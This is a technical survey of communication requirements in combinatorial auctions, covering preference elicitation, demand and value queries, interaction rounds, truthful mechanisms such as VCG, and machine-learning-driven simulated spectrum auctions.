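The grid auction becomes easy if demand queries can quote a separate price for each bundle. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, designed an auction that uses such prices. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and deals with the auction on its behalf. The proxy keeps a provisional list of bundles and their values. It assumes that any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle inside it, or nothing if there is none. The lists start empty, and the auction repeats four steps:

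1. The auctioneer works out the best allocation according to the provisional lists, and bundle prices that support it.
2. Each bidder sees its proposed bundle and its prices, and either accepts or names a bundle it would prefer.
3. If every bidder accepts, the auction ends.
4. Otherwise, each dissatisfied bidder states its values for the proposed bundle and the one it prefers. The proxy must have been wrong about at least one of them. It takes a bundle it was wrong about, drops every item whose removal leaves the value unchanged, and adds the rest to its list.

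An allocation that every bidder accepts is efficient even if the lists are incomplete, because it meets both conditions for supporting prices. The auctioneer's calculation ensures that the allocation maximizes revenue at the given prices, and the bidders' replies confirm that none of them prefers another bundle.

Suppose company 1 values licences A and B together at 100 and either alone at 10, while company 2 values either licence, or both, at 75. The first proposal allocates nothing and sets all prices to zero. Company 1 asks for the pair. Its proxy checks whether it can drop either licence, finds that a single one is worth only 10, and lists the pair at 100. Company 2 asks for A, and its proxy lists A at 75. The second proposal gives the pair to company 1 at a price of 80, with single licences priced at zero because they are not on company 1's list. Company 1 accepts, since the pair gives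 it a surplus of 20 and a free licence would give it only 10. Company 2 must pay 75 for A or for the pair but nothing for B, so it asks for B, and its proxy adds B at 75. The third proposal sets company 2's price for any bundle at 75, and both companies accept. The auction ends with only the pair on company 1's list, although the complete list would also include each licence at 10.

The choice of supporting prices affects how long the auction lasts. At a price of 95 for the pair, company 1 would have asked for a free licence instead, and its proxy would have had to add another bid to the list. Lahaie and Parkes conjectured that lower supporting prices lead to less disclosure.

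If a bidder's complete list has *t* bundles and the auction has *m* items, a proxy can learn the list with *t* + 1 checks and at most *tm* value queries. For ten items and five bundles, that is 6 checks and 50 value queries, compared with 1,023 values in a full table. In the auction, each check becomes a demand query, and the proxy needs up to two more value queries after each rejection to find its mistake, for a total of at most 60 value queries. A bidder may also answer more than six demand queries, because a rejection by any bidder leads to a new proposal. With two such bidders, there can be eleven proposals.

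These numbers depend on the length of the list, which can be exponential in *m*. If a bidder's values are additive and every item is worth something, each bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it, so the list contains all 2^*m* − 1 bundles. A proxy could instead represent the valuation as a sum of terms, which takes only *m* terms for an additive bidder. But a sum would need 2^*m* − 1 terms to cancel out the double counting for a bidder who wants any one item and has no use for a second, whereas a list would need only *m* bids. *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie, 2007) therefore lets each bidder's proxy use its own representation within the same auction.

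Bidders with short lists could instead submit them at the start, and communication would still be polynomial. Lahaie and Parkes argued that their method saves bidders the work of formulating a list and may end before they have disclosed everything the list would contain.

### When demand queries are the wrong questions

Even with a price for every bundle, demand queries can require the exponential communication that Segal described. Nisan and Segal (2004) proved this in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* for two bidders who value any bundle at 0 or 1. Bundles of more than half the items are worth 1, and bundles of fewer than half are worth 0. Each bidder would get a bundle worth 1 in more than half of the possible even splits, so at least one split must satisfy both bidders, and the auctioneer has to find such a split.

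Counting is a quick way to find a split that both bidders like. The auctioneer divides the splits into two groups of nearly equal size and asks each bidder how many it likes in each group. In at least one group, the two counts add up to more than the number of splits in the group, so both bidders must like at least one of the same splits. The auctioneer keeps that group, divides it again, and continues until one split is left. With forty items this takes about 5,500 bits, and Nisan and Segal note that a more elaborate protocol needs only about 200.

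With demand queries, the auctioneer may need at least 69 billion questions to do any better than giving everything to one bidder. Each reply names only one bundle, and whenever one bidder names a half-sized bundle it likes, the other may dislike that split. This can continue until the second bidder has rejected nearly half of all the splits. Nisan and Segal also found a probability distribution that requires exponentially many demand queries on average. But if each bidder likes at least two-thirds of the splits, proposing splits at random takes at most six queries on average.

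Ranking questions, such as "What is your hundredth-best bundle?", work well here because they can reveal how many splits in a group a bidder likes. But when only one item is for sale, every bidder ranks having it above not having it, so rankings cannot show who values it most. Nisan and Segal left open whether any restricted set of questions avoids an exponential increase for every class of valuations.

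### One round or several

In most of the protocols above, later questions depend on earlier answers. Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) studied what is lost when bidders must each send a single message, all at the same time, in *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*. Their simplest market has *n* bidders and *n* items, and each bidder wants any one item from a private set.

Suppose each of a million bidders wants about 1,000 items from a pool of 2,000 popular ones, and one item outside the pool. A bidder cannot tell from its own set which item is the unpopular one, and a short message cannot describe the whole set. At most 2,000 bidders can get a popular item, so most can be satisfied only by their unpopular one. Dobzinski and colleagues proved that a single round of short messages can therefore guarantee at most roughly 1/√*n* of the greatest welfare, where *n* is the number of bidders.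 Here that is one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Bidders can achieve about that share by each naming a random item they want.

In a second round, bidders can see which items are taken and ask for others. With *k* rounds, they can secure a share on the order of 1/*n*^(1/(*k* + 1)). For a million bidders, that is about one in a hundred with two rounds and one in ten with five. With a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, an ascending auction can secure any fixed share below 100%. In each round, every bidder without an item names one of the cheapest items it wants, chosen at random. Each named item goes to one of the bidders who named it, and its price rises by a small step. In any round, either many prices rise or many bidders find that at least half of their cheapest items have become more expensive, and neither can happen very often. If bidders spoke one at a time, the auction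 could take a number of steps proportional to *n*.

Dobzinski and colleagues did not show that this many rounds are necessary. In *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction*, Alon, Nisan and colleagues (2015) proved that with short messages the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log *n*, and conjectured that the true rate is log *n*. For a million bidders, log₂ *n* is about 20 and log₂ log₂ *n* is about 4. The theorem concerns growth, and its bound is weak at that size. For a single round, its formula rules out only shares above about 57%, even before allowing for an unknown constant.

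With no limit on the number of rounds, bidders can find the best possible matching without describing their sets in full. Blikstad, van den Brand and colleagues (2022) showed in *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* that two parties who each know part of who wants what can find such a matching by exchanging a number of bits proportional to *n*, apart from logarithmic factors. Sending all the information would take on the order of *n*² bits.

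Rounds matter more for subadditive bidders, whose full valuations are exponentially long. Assadi proved that when messages have polynomial length, *r* rounds cannot guarantee more than a share on the order of *r*/*m*^(1/(2*r* + 1)) of the optimal welfare. For a single round, this roughly matches the cube-root loss of the one-message protocol described earlier. Guaranteeing any fixed share therefore takes at least on the order of log *m*/log log *m* rounds. In the proof, each hard auction contains many smaller ones, only one of which matters, and the bidders need a round to find out which. Dobzinski and colleagues had already shown that about log *m* rounds are enough to keep the loss to a factor polynomial in log *m*.

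A single message has to be long because the sender does not know what the other bidders want. Dobzinski and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding an exactly efficient allocation when bidders have gross-substitutes valuations. Suppose the second bidder has additive values, with some items worth zero, one worth *x* and the rest worth a great deal. The first bidder should then receive the zero-value items, plus the item worth *x* if adding it to them raises the first bidder's value by more than *x*. By trying different values of *x*, anyone who has the first bidder's message could work out how much any item adds to any bundle. The message must therefore encode the whole valuation, and some gross-substitutes valuations have no description of polynomial length.

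Knowing the distributions of bidders' valuations can make up for having only one round. If the valuations are subadditive and independent, and everyone knows the distributions, each bidder can work out a bid for every item from its own valuation and what it expects of the others. Dobzinski and colleagues cite a proof that giving each item to its highest bidder then achieves, on average, at least half of the maximum welfare. Each bidder sends only one message, with one number per item. The one-round lower bound of Dobzinski and colleagues shows that no such guarantee is possible when the valuations may be correlated.

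## What it adds to make truthful answers worthwhile

The protocols described so far assume that bidders answer honestly, but a bidder may do better by lying. In the three-licence auction, bidder 1 gets A and B, which are worth 10 to it, and bidder 2 gets C, which is worth 3. If each bidder paid its stated value for what it won, honesty would leave bidder 1 with no surplus. By claiming that AB and ABC were worth only 6 each, it would still win AB and keep a surplus of 4. The right payments remove this incentive to lie, but a protocol that finds a good allocation may not reveal enough information for the seller to calculate them.

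### Charging bidders for what they cost others

The standard solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. (A mechanism here means a protocol together with payments.) The seller finds an efficient allocation and charges each bidder the amount by which its presence reduces the welfare of the others:

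payment = (the most welfare the others could have without this bidder) − (the others' welfare in the chosen allocation)

Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get all three licences, worth 6 to it, instead of C alone, worth 3. Bidder 1 therefore pays the difference, 3. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get all three licences, worth 11 to it, instead of AB, worth 10, so bidder 2 pays 1. Bidder 1's surplus is 7 and bidder 2's is 2.

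If bidder 1 now claims that AB is worth only 6, it still pays 3, because its payment depends on bidder 2's values. If bidder 2 claims that every bundle containing A is worth 12, it wins A but pays 11 − 3 = 8 for a licence worth 4. In general, a bidder's surplus equals total welfare minus what the others could achieve without it. The bidder cannot affect the second amount, so it does best when total welfare is greatest, and an efficient protocol maximizes welfare when answers are honest.

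To calculate the payments, the seller can run the protocol once with all the bidders and then once more without each bidder in turn, so Nisan and Segal say that VCG payments multiply the communication needed for exact efficiency by at most *n* + 1. The actual increase may be much smaller. In the three-licence auction, the payments depend on four values (10, 3, 11 and 6), all of which are among the six that were enough to find the allocation. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that the payments add nothing to the communication needed for verification when there is a single item, or when there is one unit of each item and every bidder wants only one item. With several units of each item, in some cases no protocol improves on the repeated runs by more than a constant factor.

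Another scheme, which Nisan and Segal credit to Stefan Reichelstein, needs only one extra value from each bidder. After the protocol ends, each bidder states what its own bundle is worth, and the seller pays each bidder the total that the others stated. Bidder 1 would receive 3 and bidder 2 would receive 10, so each would end up with 13, the total welfare. This gives the bidders a common goal, but the seller must pay out *n* − 1 times the total welfare. VCG payments recover this money by charging each bidder a fee equal to the welfare the others could achieve without it, which is 6 for bidder 1 and 11 for bidder 2. The additional runs are needed only to calculate these fees.

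### Why approximation breaks the remedy

Both schemes rely on the protocol being exactly efficient, but the item-by-item protocol for submodular bidders only approximates efficiency. In the earlier example, bidder 1 values A at 1.01, B at 1, and both together at 1.01, while bidder 2 wants only A, at 1. Honest answers give A to bidder 1, for a welfare of 1.01. Under the VCG formula, bidder 1 pays 1 and has a surplus of 0.01. If bidder 1 claims that A is worthless to it, bidder 2 gets A, bidder 1 gets B for nothing, and bidder 1's surplus rises to 1.

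This particular lie raises welfare to 2, but bidder 1 can only choose it by guessing bidder 2's values. Bidders' answers then depend on their beliefs about one another, and a guarantee that assumes honest answers no longer applies. Nisan and Segal note that if bidders have correct beliefs about the probabilities, the strategies that maximise expected welfare still form an equilibrium. But the bidders would have to work out those strategies and all settle on the same ones.

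A seller can still use VCG payments if it considers only a limited set of allocations and finds the best of them exactly. The simplest version sells everything as one bundle, at the second-highest bidder's value. According to Qiu, the best deterministic truthful mechanisms known are of this type. Their guarantees are weak: with polynomial communication, they secure a share of the optimal welfare on the order of √(log *m*/*m*) for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, and log *m*/*m* for general valuations. For 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, those shares are about 1/27 and 1/750. If bidders are honest, protocols can secure at least half for the first three classes and about 1/100 for general valuations.

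### Honest rivals and unpredictable ones

Researchers use two definitions of truthfulness. A mechanism is ex-post truthful if answering honestly is each bidder's best choice whatever valuations the others have, as long as the others follow the protocol. It is dominant-strategy truthful if answering honestly is best whatever the others do, even if their behaviour is not consistent with any valuation.

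Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and the winner pays the value the loser stated. Bidder 1, who values the item at 10, speaks first. An honest bidder 2 would state the same value whatever bidder 1 said, so bidder 1 would have nothing to gain by lying. But bidder 2 might plan to say 9 if bidder 1 says 10, and 0 if bidder 1 says 11. Bidder 1 would then get a surplus of 1 by being honest and 10 by saying 11. The auction is therefore ex-post truthful but not dominant-strategy truthful.

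If the bidders write down their values at the same time, bidder 2 cannot make its answer depend on bidder 1's, and honesty becomes a dominant strategy. This adds no communication when each message is a single number, but in a combinatorial auction a single round can require exponentially longer messages than several rounds. Nisan and Segal suggested that honesty would also become dominant if the rules banned any sequence of messages that no valuation could produce. That ban would not stop bidder 2 here. Its two planned replies, 9 and 0, are inconsistent with each other, but it only ever gives one of them, and each is consistent with some valuation.

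### When the payments cost more than the decision

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, asked how much more communication it takes to reach the same decisions when participants are selfish. In one example, bidder 1 values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and bidder 2 values it at any number from 0 to 5. Bidder 1 states its value in two bits, and bidder 2 names the winner in one. These three bits are enough to allocate the item efficiently, but no payments can make bidder 1 honest. The price bidder 1 faces must not depend on its own statement, and bidder 2 never reveals its value, so the price has to be fixed. At a price of 2.5 or less, a bidder 1 with a value of 3 would claim 4 to beat a rival with a value of 3.5. Above 2.5, a bidder 1 with a value of 2 would claim 1 to lose to a rival with a value of 1.5. A five-bit protocol solves the problem by having bidder 2 say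 which of five ranges its value is in.

Making truthful answers worthwhile increases communication at most exponentially. Participants who would otherwise exchange *b* bits in turn can instead submit complete plans at the start, stating how they would reply to every possible sequence of messages. This takes at most 2^*b* − 1 bits. Fadel and Segal showed that suitable payments then always exist, as long as some payments would make honesty worthwhile if everyone fully revealed their preferences. For efficient allocations, the increase is far smaller because bidders only need to also report their values for the outcome, as in Reichelstein's scheme.

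For decisions that are not efficient, computing payments that make truthful answers worthwhile can require exponentially more communication than computing the outcome alone. *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2020) and *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) independently give examples for ex-post truthfulness. In the example by Rubinstein and colleagues, Bob holds a string of *n* binary digits, and the right outcome depends on Alice's preferences and one of those digits. Alice tells Bob her preferences, and Bob looks up the digit and announces the outcome, which takes on the order of log *n* bits in total. But the payments that keep Alice honest must behave like a binary number built from all of Bob's digits, so computing them takes on the order of *n* bits. In a second example,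 dominant-strategy truthfulness requires exponentially more communication than ex-post truthfulness.

Both examples are artificial. Fadel and Segal had shown that ex-post truthfulness adds at most 2(γ + 1) bits when there are two participants whose values have γ bits each, so it can add a lot of communication in that case only if the values are extremely precise. Dobzinski and Ron found a gap without such precision by adding a third participant.

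### Truthful auctions that secure a smaller share

A seller of spectrum licences may accept any truthful mechanism that achieves a good share of the maximum welfare, whatever its decision rule. To find the limits of such mechanisms, researchers study the menu each bidder faces, which lists a price for every bundle it could get. In an ex-post truthful mechanism, the menu depends only on the other bidders' valuations, and the bidder receives the bundle it likes best at those prices. Dobzinski proved in 2016 that, for sufficiently rich classes of valuations, the mechanism's communication cannot be much less than the communication needed to learn one bidder's whole menu. It follows that, for two XOS bidders, a one-round protocol with polynomial communication can match the guarantee of any deterministic truthful mechanism that also uses polynomial communication.

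*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Nontruthful Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2022) then proved that no such one-round protocol can guarantee more than 3/4 − 1/240 of the optimal welfare, or about 74.6%. If XOS bidders are assumed to answer honestly, 75% can be guaranteed. The difference is tiny, but this was the first proof that requiring truthfulness reduces the share of optimal welfare a combinatorial auction can guarantee with polynomial communication.

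*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, by Ron, Thomas and colleagues, proves a larger gap. For three bidders who are each either subadditive or single-minded, protocols that assume honest bidders guarantee 50% of the optimal welfare, but deterministic ex-post truthful mechanisms can guarantee at most 36.6% without exponential communication. Truthful mechanisms do worse because they must price a bundle without knowing how much the other bidders would lose by giving it up.

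Suppose two subadditive bidders could achieve a welfare of 1 between them, and a third bidder wants only the bundle *S*, which the seller offers it at a price of *p*. If the third bidder values *S* at slightly more than *p*, it buys *S*. The remaining items may be worth almost nothing to the other two, so welfare is about *p* when 1 was possible. If the third bidder values *S* at slightly less than *p*, it does not buy. The other two might have achieved 1 even without *S*, so the best total was about 1 + *p*, but with limited communication the seller can count on only 1/2 from them. The guaranteed share of the best possible welfare is therefore at most the smaller of *p* and 1/(2 + 2*p*). The best price makes these equal, at *p* = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366.

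For XOS bidders, the best known deterministic truthful mechanism secures a share that shrinks towards zero as items are added, but nobody has proved that a fixed share is impossible. With randomized mechanisms, the share shrinks much more slowly, as a power of 1/log log *m*.

### Gross substitutes with unpredictable rivals

When bidders have gross substitutes valuations and report honestly, they can reach full efficiency with polynomial communication, and VCG payments make the protocol ex-post truthful with modest extra communication. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak showed that no dominant-strategy truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can reach full efficiency, but left open whether one could come close. Qiu settled this for deterministic mechanisms in October 2026, proving that no such mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal welfare.

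Qiu's theorems apply to mechanisms in which honest bidders never make a loss and the seller never pays the bidders. If such a mechanism uses at most 2^γ bits, where γ is between log *m* and *m*, the guaranteed share is at most on the order of (γ/*m*)^(1/7) for gross substitutes, (γ/*m*)^(1/5) for XOS valuations and γ/*m* for general valuations. Polynomial communication corresponds to γ proportional to log *m*. The table compares the shares for polynomial communication and many bidders, ignoring constant factors.

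| Class | Honest bidders | Best deterministic ex-post truthful mechanism known | Limit for deterministic dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 100% | 100% | (log *m*/*m*)^(1/7) |
| XOS | 63.2% | (log *m*/*m*)^(1/2) | (log *m*/*m*)^(1/5) |
| General | 1/√*m* | log *m*/*m* | log *m*/*m* |

The bound for general valuations is tight, because Qiu and Matthew Weinberg published a mechanism in 2024 that achieves it. Qiu thinks the other two could be improved. All three bounds are asymptotic and imply little about auctions of realistic size. The proof for gross substitutes excludes nothing until (*m*/γ)^(1/7) exceeds 800, which requires more than 10^20 items.

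The proof converts a good dominant-strategy truthful mechanism into a good one-round protocol. Suppose that, at the first point where any bidder's message depends on its valuation, bidder 1 should send X or Y. A rival that has not yet committed could plan to leave bidder 1 a valuable item cheaply after X and compete fiercely for it after Y, much as bidder 2 did in the sale of a single item. Bidder 1 would then send X even when Y was the honest message. To prevent this, the mechanism must make every rival reveal something about how much it wants the item, in a message sent at the same time as bidder 1's.

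The rivals' messages now matter too, and the other bidders could reward or punish those messages in the same way. Honesty remains a dominant strategy only if an honest first message guarantees a bidder nearly the surplus it would get if its rivals cooperated. Anyone who reads only the first messages can therefore work out which bidders are guaranteed something valuable, and allocate the items accordingly.

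But one round of short messages is not enough in the auctions Qiu constructs. Bidders belong to groups, and everyone in a group has the same exponentially long list of bundles. Exactly one member of the group values each bundle highly. Only one bundle on the list matters, because the others all contain many items from a small pool that every group wants. The bidders do not know which bundle matters, and they cannot specify in a short message which bundles on the list they value.

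Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak had used a similar argument for bidders with all-or-nothing values, where any surplus showed that a bidder had received what it wanted. A gross-substitutes bidder may instead get a small surplus from a few stray items. Qiu solves this by doubling the value of a few randomly chosen bundles on each bidder's list. A short message cannot rule out that the bundle that matters is one of them. If a bidder who values that bundle at 1 receives it, the price is at most 1. A bidder who values it at 2 could imitate the first bidder and gain at least 1, so the mechanism must offer the second bidder a surplus of at least 1.

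Even randomized dominant-strategy truthful mechanisms with only two bidders need exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the optimal welfare for a subclass of gross substitutes valuations. Qiu reports that the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro largely generated the proof of this result and helped with the other proofs.

Qiu also found a randomized dominant-strategy truthful mechanism that guarantees 61.8% of the optimal welfare for two submodular bidders. No truthful mechanism with polynomial communication, even one that was only ex-post truthful, had previously beaten one half. The mechanism gives each item to bidder 1 with probability 38.2%, gives it to bidder 2 with the same probability, and puts it up for sale with probability 23.6%. The bidders simultaneously state how much value each item for sale would add to the items they already have. Each bidder may then buy any of the items for which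 it stated the higher number, paying the other bidder's number for each.

A bidder's statements never affect the prices it pays. A bidder that overstates an item's value can gain only the right to buy it for more than it would add, and with submodular values the item would add even less alongside other purchases. If values are nearly additive, the sale allocates items to the right bidders. If they are far from additive, some items may go unsold, but the random allocation then does better than half.

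### What a shared goal removes

If all the bidders wanted the greatest total welfare, the seller would need no payments and no extra runs. Nobody would have a reason to plan a hostile reply, so honesty would only need to be best when the others follow the protocol. In the approximate protocol, bidder 1's false claim about A would be a helpful correction, but it would still depend on a good guess about bidder 2.

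Fadel and Segal give an example in which making honesty worthwhile exponentially increases the communication needed. A manager wants one of 1,024 results, and an expert knows which of 1,024 actions leads to each. If the expert is honest, the manager names the result and the expert names the action, which takes 20 bits. But an expert with private preferences among the actions would always name their favourite. The expert will be honest only without knowing which result the manager wants, so they must describe how actions lead to results before finding out. A full description takes about 8,770 bits, and Fadel and Segal proved that any protocol in which honesty is the expert's best choice on average needs more than 400. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) established a similar exponential gap for a seller who wants to maximise revenue, even when the buyer's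 values have only a fixed number of digits.

An expert who wanted the same result as the manager would need only the 20 bits. The lower bounds for honest bidders would still hold. They apply equally to people, or a person and an AI assistant, who share a goal but have separate information about how to achieve it.

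## What simulated auctions show, from early query methods to language models

The theorems leave open how much a seller would have to ask in an ordinary auction, so researchers have studied this by simulation. A program generates the bidders' valuations and answers the auctioneer's questions, so the experimenter can calculate the greatest possible welfare and compare it with what the auction achieved. With few exceptions, the simulated bidders are honest and, unlike real bidders, make no mistakes.

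### Random values and exact answers

Hudson and Sandholm ran the first experiments on the elicitation methods that Conen and Sandholm had proposed. Existing generators of artificial auctions gave each bidder only a short list of bundles it wanted, so the bidder could just send its list. Hudson and Sandholm therefore wrote a generator that gives a bidder a separate value for almost every bundle. It goes through the bundles in random order and draws each value uniformly from the range that free disposal allows, given the values already drawn. The resulting valuations contain both complements and substitutes.

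With two bidders and ten items, there are 2,046 values to learn. An auctioneer that asked for them in random order, skipping any it could infer, needed almost all of them to find an efficient allocation and prove it efficient. When the auctioneer asked a bidder about a bundle only if some allocation still in contention gave that bidder that bundle, it needed 361 values on average, or 17.6% of the total. That share fell as the number of items rose. An auctioneer that instead asked about whichever bundle appeared in the most remaining allocations needed between about half of the values and all of them, depending on how it broke ties.

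Easier questions reduced the effort a little further. When asking a bidder which of two bundles it prefers was assumed to take a tenth as much effort as asking for a value, alternating between the two lowered the average effort for ten items from 361 to 324. Hudson and Sandholm also let bidders give rough bounds on a value and refine them only when the auctioneer needed more precision. With eight items, working out every value exactly would have taken 1,020 units of effort. Rough bounds reduced this to 230, and bounds combined with comparisons reduced it to 172.

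The number of questions can grow with the number of items even as the share of values queried falls. For two bidders and thirty items, 1% of the values would be more than 21 million. Asking only 100 questions would mean querying about one value in 21 million, and the experiments were too small to show whether the share would fall that far. They stopped at ten items, or twelve for the search down the bidders' rankings. The program kept an explicit list of every possible allocation, and one of the methods took more than two days for a run with ten items.

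### How a fitted model chooses the next question

Later researchers gave up proving that the allocation was efficient. They fixed the number of questions in advance, at 100 or 500 per bidder, and tried to get as much welfare as possible out of them. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, did this by fitting a statistical model to each bidder's answers, which predicts the values of bundles the bidder has not yet considered. The auction opens with value queries about random bundles, so that the models have something to fit. Each round then has five steps:

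1. The auctioneer fits a separate model to each bidder's answers so far.
2. It finds the allocation with the greatest predicted welfare.
3. It asks each bidder to value the bundle it would receive in that allocation. If a bidder has already valued that bundle, the auctioneer finds the best predicted allocation that gives the bidder a new one, and asks about that instead.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with each bidder left out in turn, as VCG payments require.
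5. It adds the answers to its records and begins the next round.

After the last question, the auctioneer chooses the best allocation based only on the values bidders stated. The predictions affect which questions bidders receive but are not treated as bids.

The three-licence auction from the first section illustrates this, using the simplest model and omitting step 4. The model is additive, and it chooses the three licence values that fit the answers best by least squares. Suppose the opening questions reveal that bidder 1 values C at 1, AC at 3 and ABC at 11, while bidder 2 values A at 4, C at 3 and BC at 5.

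| Round | Bidder | Fitted values of A, B and C | Next question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 8, 1 | B | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4, 2, 3 | AC | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4, 4, 1 | AB | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3, 2.7, 2.3 | ABC | 6 |

In the first round, the model attributes the whole difference in value between ABC and AC to licence B, and predicts that bidder 1 would pay 8 for B alone. When asked, bidder 1 answers only 2. The refitted model spreads the value over A and B, and its best predicted allocation now gives AB to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2, which is efficient. Bidder 2 has already valued C, so the auctioneer asks it about ABC instead.

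The model still estimates AB at 8 when it is worth 10, because an additive model cannot represent complements. The error does no harm here, since the model only has to identify the right bundle and the bidder then supplies its value. The auctioneer has used ten of the fourteen values, which is only a small reduction, but the number of questions does not have to grow with the number of bundles.

All the questions in step 3 normally come from a single allocation. If the auctioneer chose a promising bundle for each bidder separately, the bundles would often overlap, so the bidders could not all win them.

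### Results on simulated spectrum auctions

Most of this work uses the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, software that generates artificial bidders for spectrum licences and calculates the best allocation. It offers several models of how bidders value licences:

| Model | Licences | Bidders | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 18 | 7 | Every additional licence of interest raises the bundle's value by a certain percentage |
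| Local synergy | 18 | 6 | Licences next to each other on a grid are worth more together |
| Single-region | 29, of 3 types | 7 | Imitates British 4G auctions |
| Multi-region | 98, of 42 types | 10 | Imitates a large Canadian auction, with values that depend on region and frequency |

Brero and colleagues compared their method with the combinatorial clock auction, which several governments have used to sell spectrum. In each round of the first phase, bidders name the bundle they would buy at current prices. The price of each item rises over the rounds until demand no longer exceeds supply. In the second phase, bidders may state values for further bundles of their choice.

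In the multi-region model, the learned auction asked each bidder 500 value queries and reached 96.4% of the greatest possible welfare, averaged over 50 auctions. The clock auction reached 94.2%, and handing out the licences at random yields 34.4%. The clock auction required more work from its bidders, who answered about 140 demand queries without error, then valued every bundle they had asked for and the 500 bundles that looked most profitable at the final prices.

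In the smaller models, the two auctions performed almost equally well. Both reached 100% in the global synergy model, where the learned auction asked only 100 questions. In the local synergy model, the clock auction was slightly ahead, with 99.9% against 99.6%. Brero and colleagues explain that most bidders in that model care about few bundles, so 500 well-chosen bids come close to describing all their preferences. They also let one bidder in the learned auction overstate its values, using information about the others that no real bidder would have, but the bidder did not gain significantly.

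Brero and colleagues used a model that represents interactions between pairs of licences. More flexible models predicted individual values more accurately, but the auctioneer could not find the best allocation for them within the one-minute limit, a computational bottleneck that more answers from the bidders would not have removed. In one test on the local synergy model, the allocation chosen with the pairwise model achieved 92.6% of the greatest welfare, against 84.7% and 87.3% for two of the more flexible models.

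Bidders may find it easier to say what they would buy than to value a bundle someone else has picked. The *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) therefore uses only demand queries, and fits its models to the replies to find prices at which supply is likely to match demand. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) combines demand queries with value queries and uses neural networks as its models. Its auction asks each bidder 40 demand queries and then up to 60 value queries. The table shows the average share of the greatest possible welfare achieved with at most 100 queries per bidder.

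| Model | Clock auction | Learned, demand queries only | Learned, value queries only | Learned, demand then value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 90.4% | 98.2% | – | 100% |
| Local synergy | 82.6% | 91.6% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Single-region | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Multi-region | 92.5% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 95.2% |

The combination performs best in every model. In the largest model, it comes within about a percentage point of the result that Brero and colleagues needed 500 questions to reach. Soumalias and colleagues estimate that two percentage points would have been worth more than $100 million in the 2014 Canadian auction.

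### Why the order of the questions matters

At the start, the auctioneer knows nothing about the bidders, so its value queries concern random bundles that a bidder may not want. A reply to a demand query always names a bundle the bidder is interested in. But demand queries with one price per item can fail to reveal a bundle needed for the best allocation, as in this example adapted from Soumalias and colleagues. Ten identical licences are for sale. Bidder 1 wants one of them and would pay 100. Bidder 2 values ten licences at 94, nine at 84 and fewer than nine at nothing. The best allocation gives bidder 1 one licence and bidder 2 nine, for a total value of 184. But bidder 2 asks for all ten at any price below 9.40 per licence and for none at any higher price.

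Bidder 2 won't ask for nine licences at any price. An auctioneer who considers only bundles that bidders have asked for therefore cannot achieve welfare above 100, which is 54% of the maximum. A single value query about nine licences solves the problem. Soumalias and colleagues proved that there are infinitely many auctions in which an auctioneer using demand queries of this kind cannot achieve noticeably more than half of the maximum welfare, however many queries they ask.

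Switching from demand queries to value queries can lower welfare. A reply to a demand query shows only that the bundle is worth at least its price. If a bidder then states its full value for another bundle, that bundle may displace others whose values the auctioneer has underestimated. In the multi-region simulations, welfare fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auctioneer needed 20 value queries per bidder to make up the loss. Soumalias and colleagues avoided the fall by first asking every bidder to value the bundle it was about to receive. When they began with value queries instead, the final result was up to five points worse.

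Asking fewer questions required much more computation. One simulated multi-region auction took a week on average, on a machine with 20 or 24 processor cores. The auction also provides no certificate of how good its result is. In the multi-region model, the auction with demand queries alone never found prices at which supply matched demand, and nobody knows whether such item prices exist. Soumalias and colleagues could calculate the 95.2% because they had the true valuations. A real auctioneer would not have these, and so could not tell whether it had reached 95% or 70%.

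### Prices chosen for what they reveal

An auctioneer that always asks the question most likely to end the auction may learn too little when it fails to do so. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 8 October 2026) illustrates this with two bidders who want the same item. Their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. The auction ends when the price is between the two values. The single price most likely to succeed is 5. If it fails, the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases is true, because neither bidder would want the item at 5 in either case. It then has to try 3 and perhaps 1. This takes 1.85 rounds on average.

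A starting price of 3.50 succeeds immediately only 35% of the time. But if both bidders want the item at that price, their values must be 6 and 5, and if neither does, they must be 2 and 1, so the second price always succeeds and the average falls to 1.65 rounds. The advantage is much larger in a similar construction with 1,000 possible pairs of values, where the greedy auctioneer needs 334 rounds on average and one that asks informative questions needs at most ten.

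Paul Tosta and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, adjusting it based on the results of whole sequences of prices. In the one-item example, all five training runs produced the informative strategy. They then tested networks on auctions with twelve items and ten bidders from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, an older generator that imitates four kinds of market. Within 50 rounds, the networks found item prices that supported an efficient allocation in 68.7% to 97.6% of the auctions, depending on the market.

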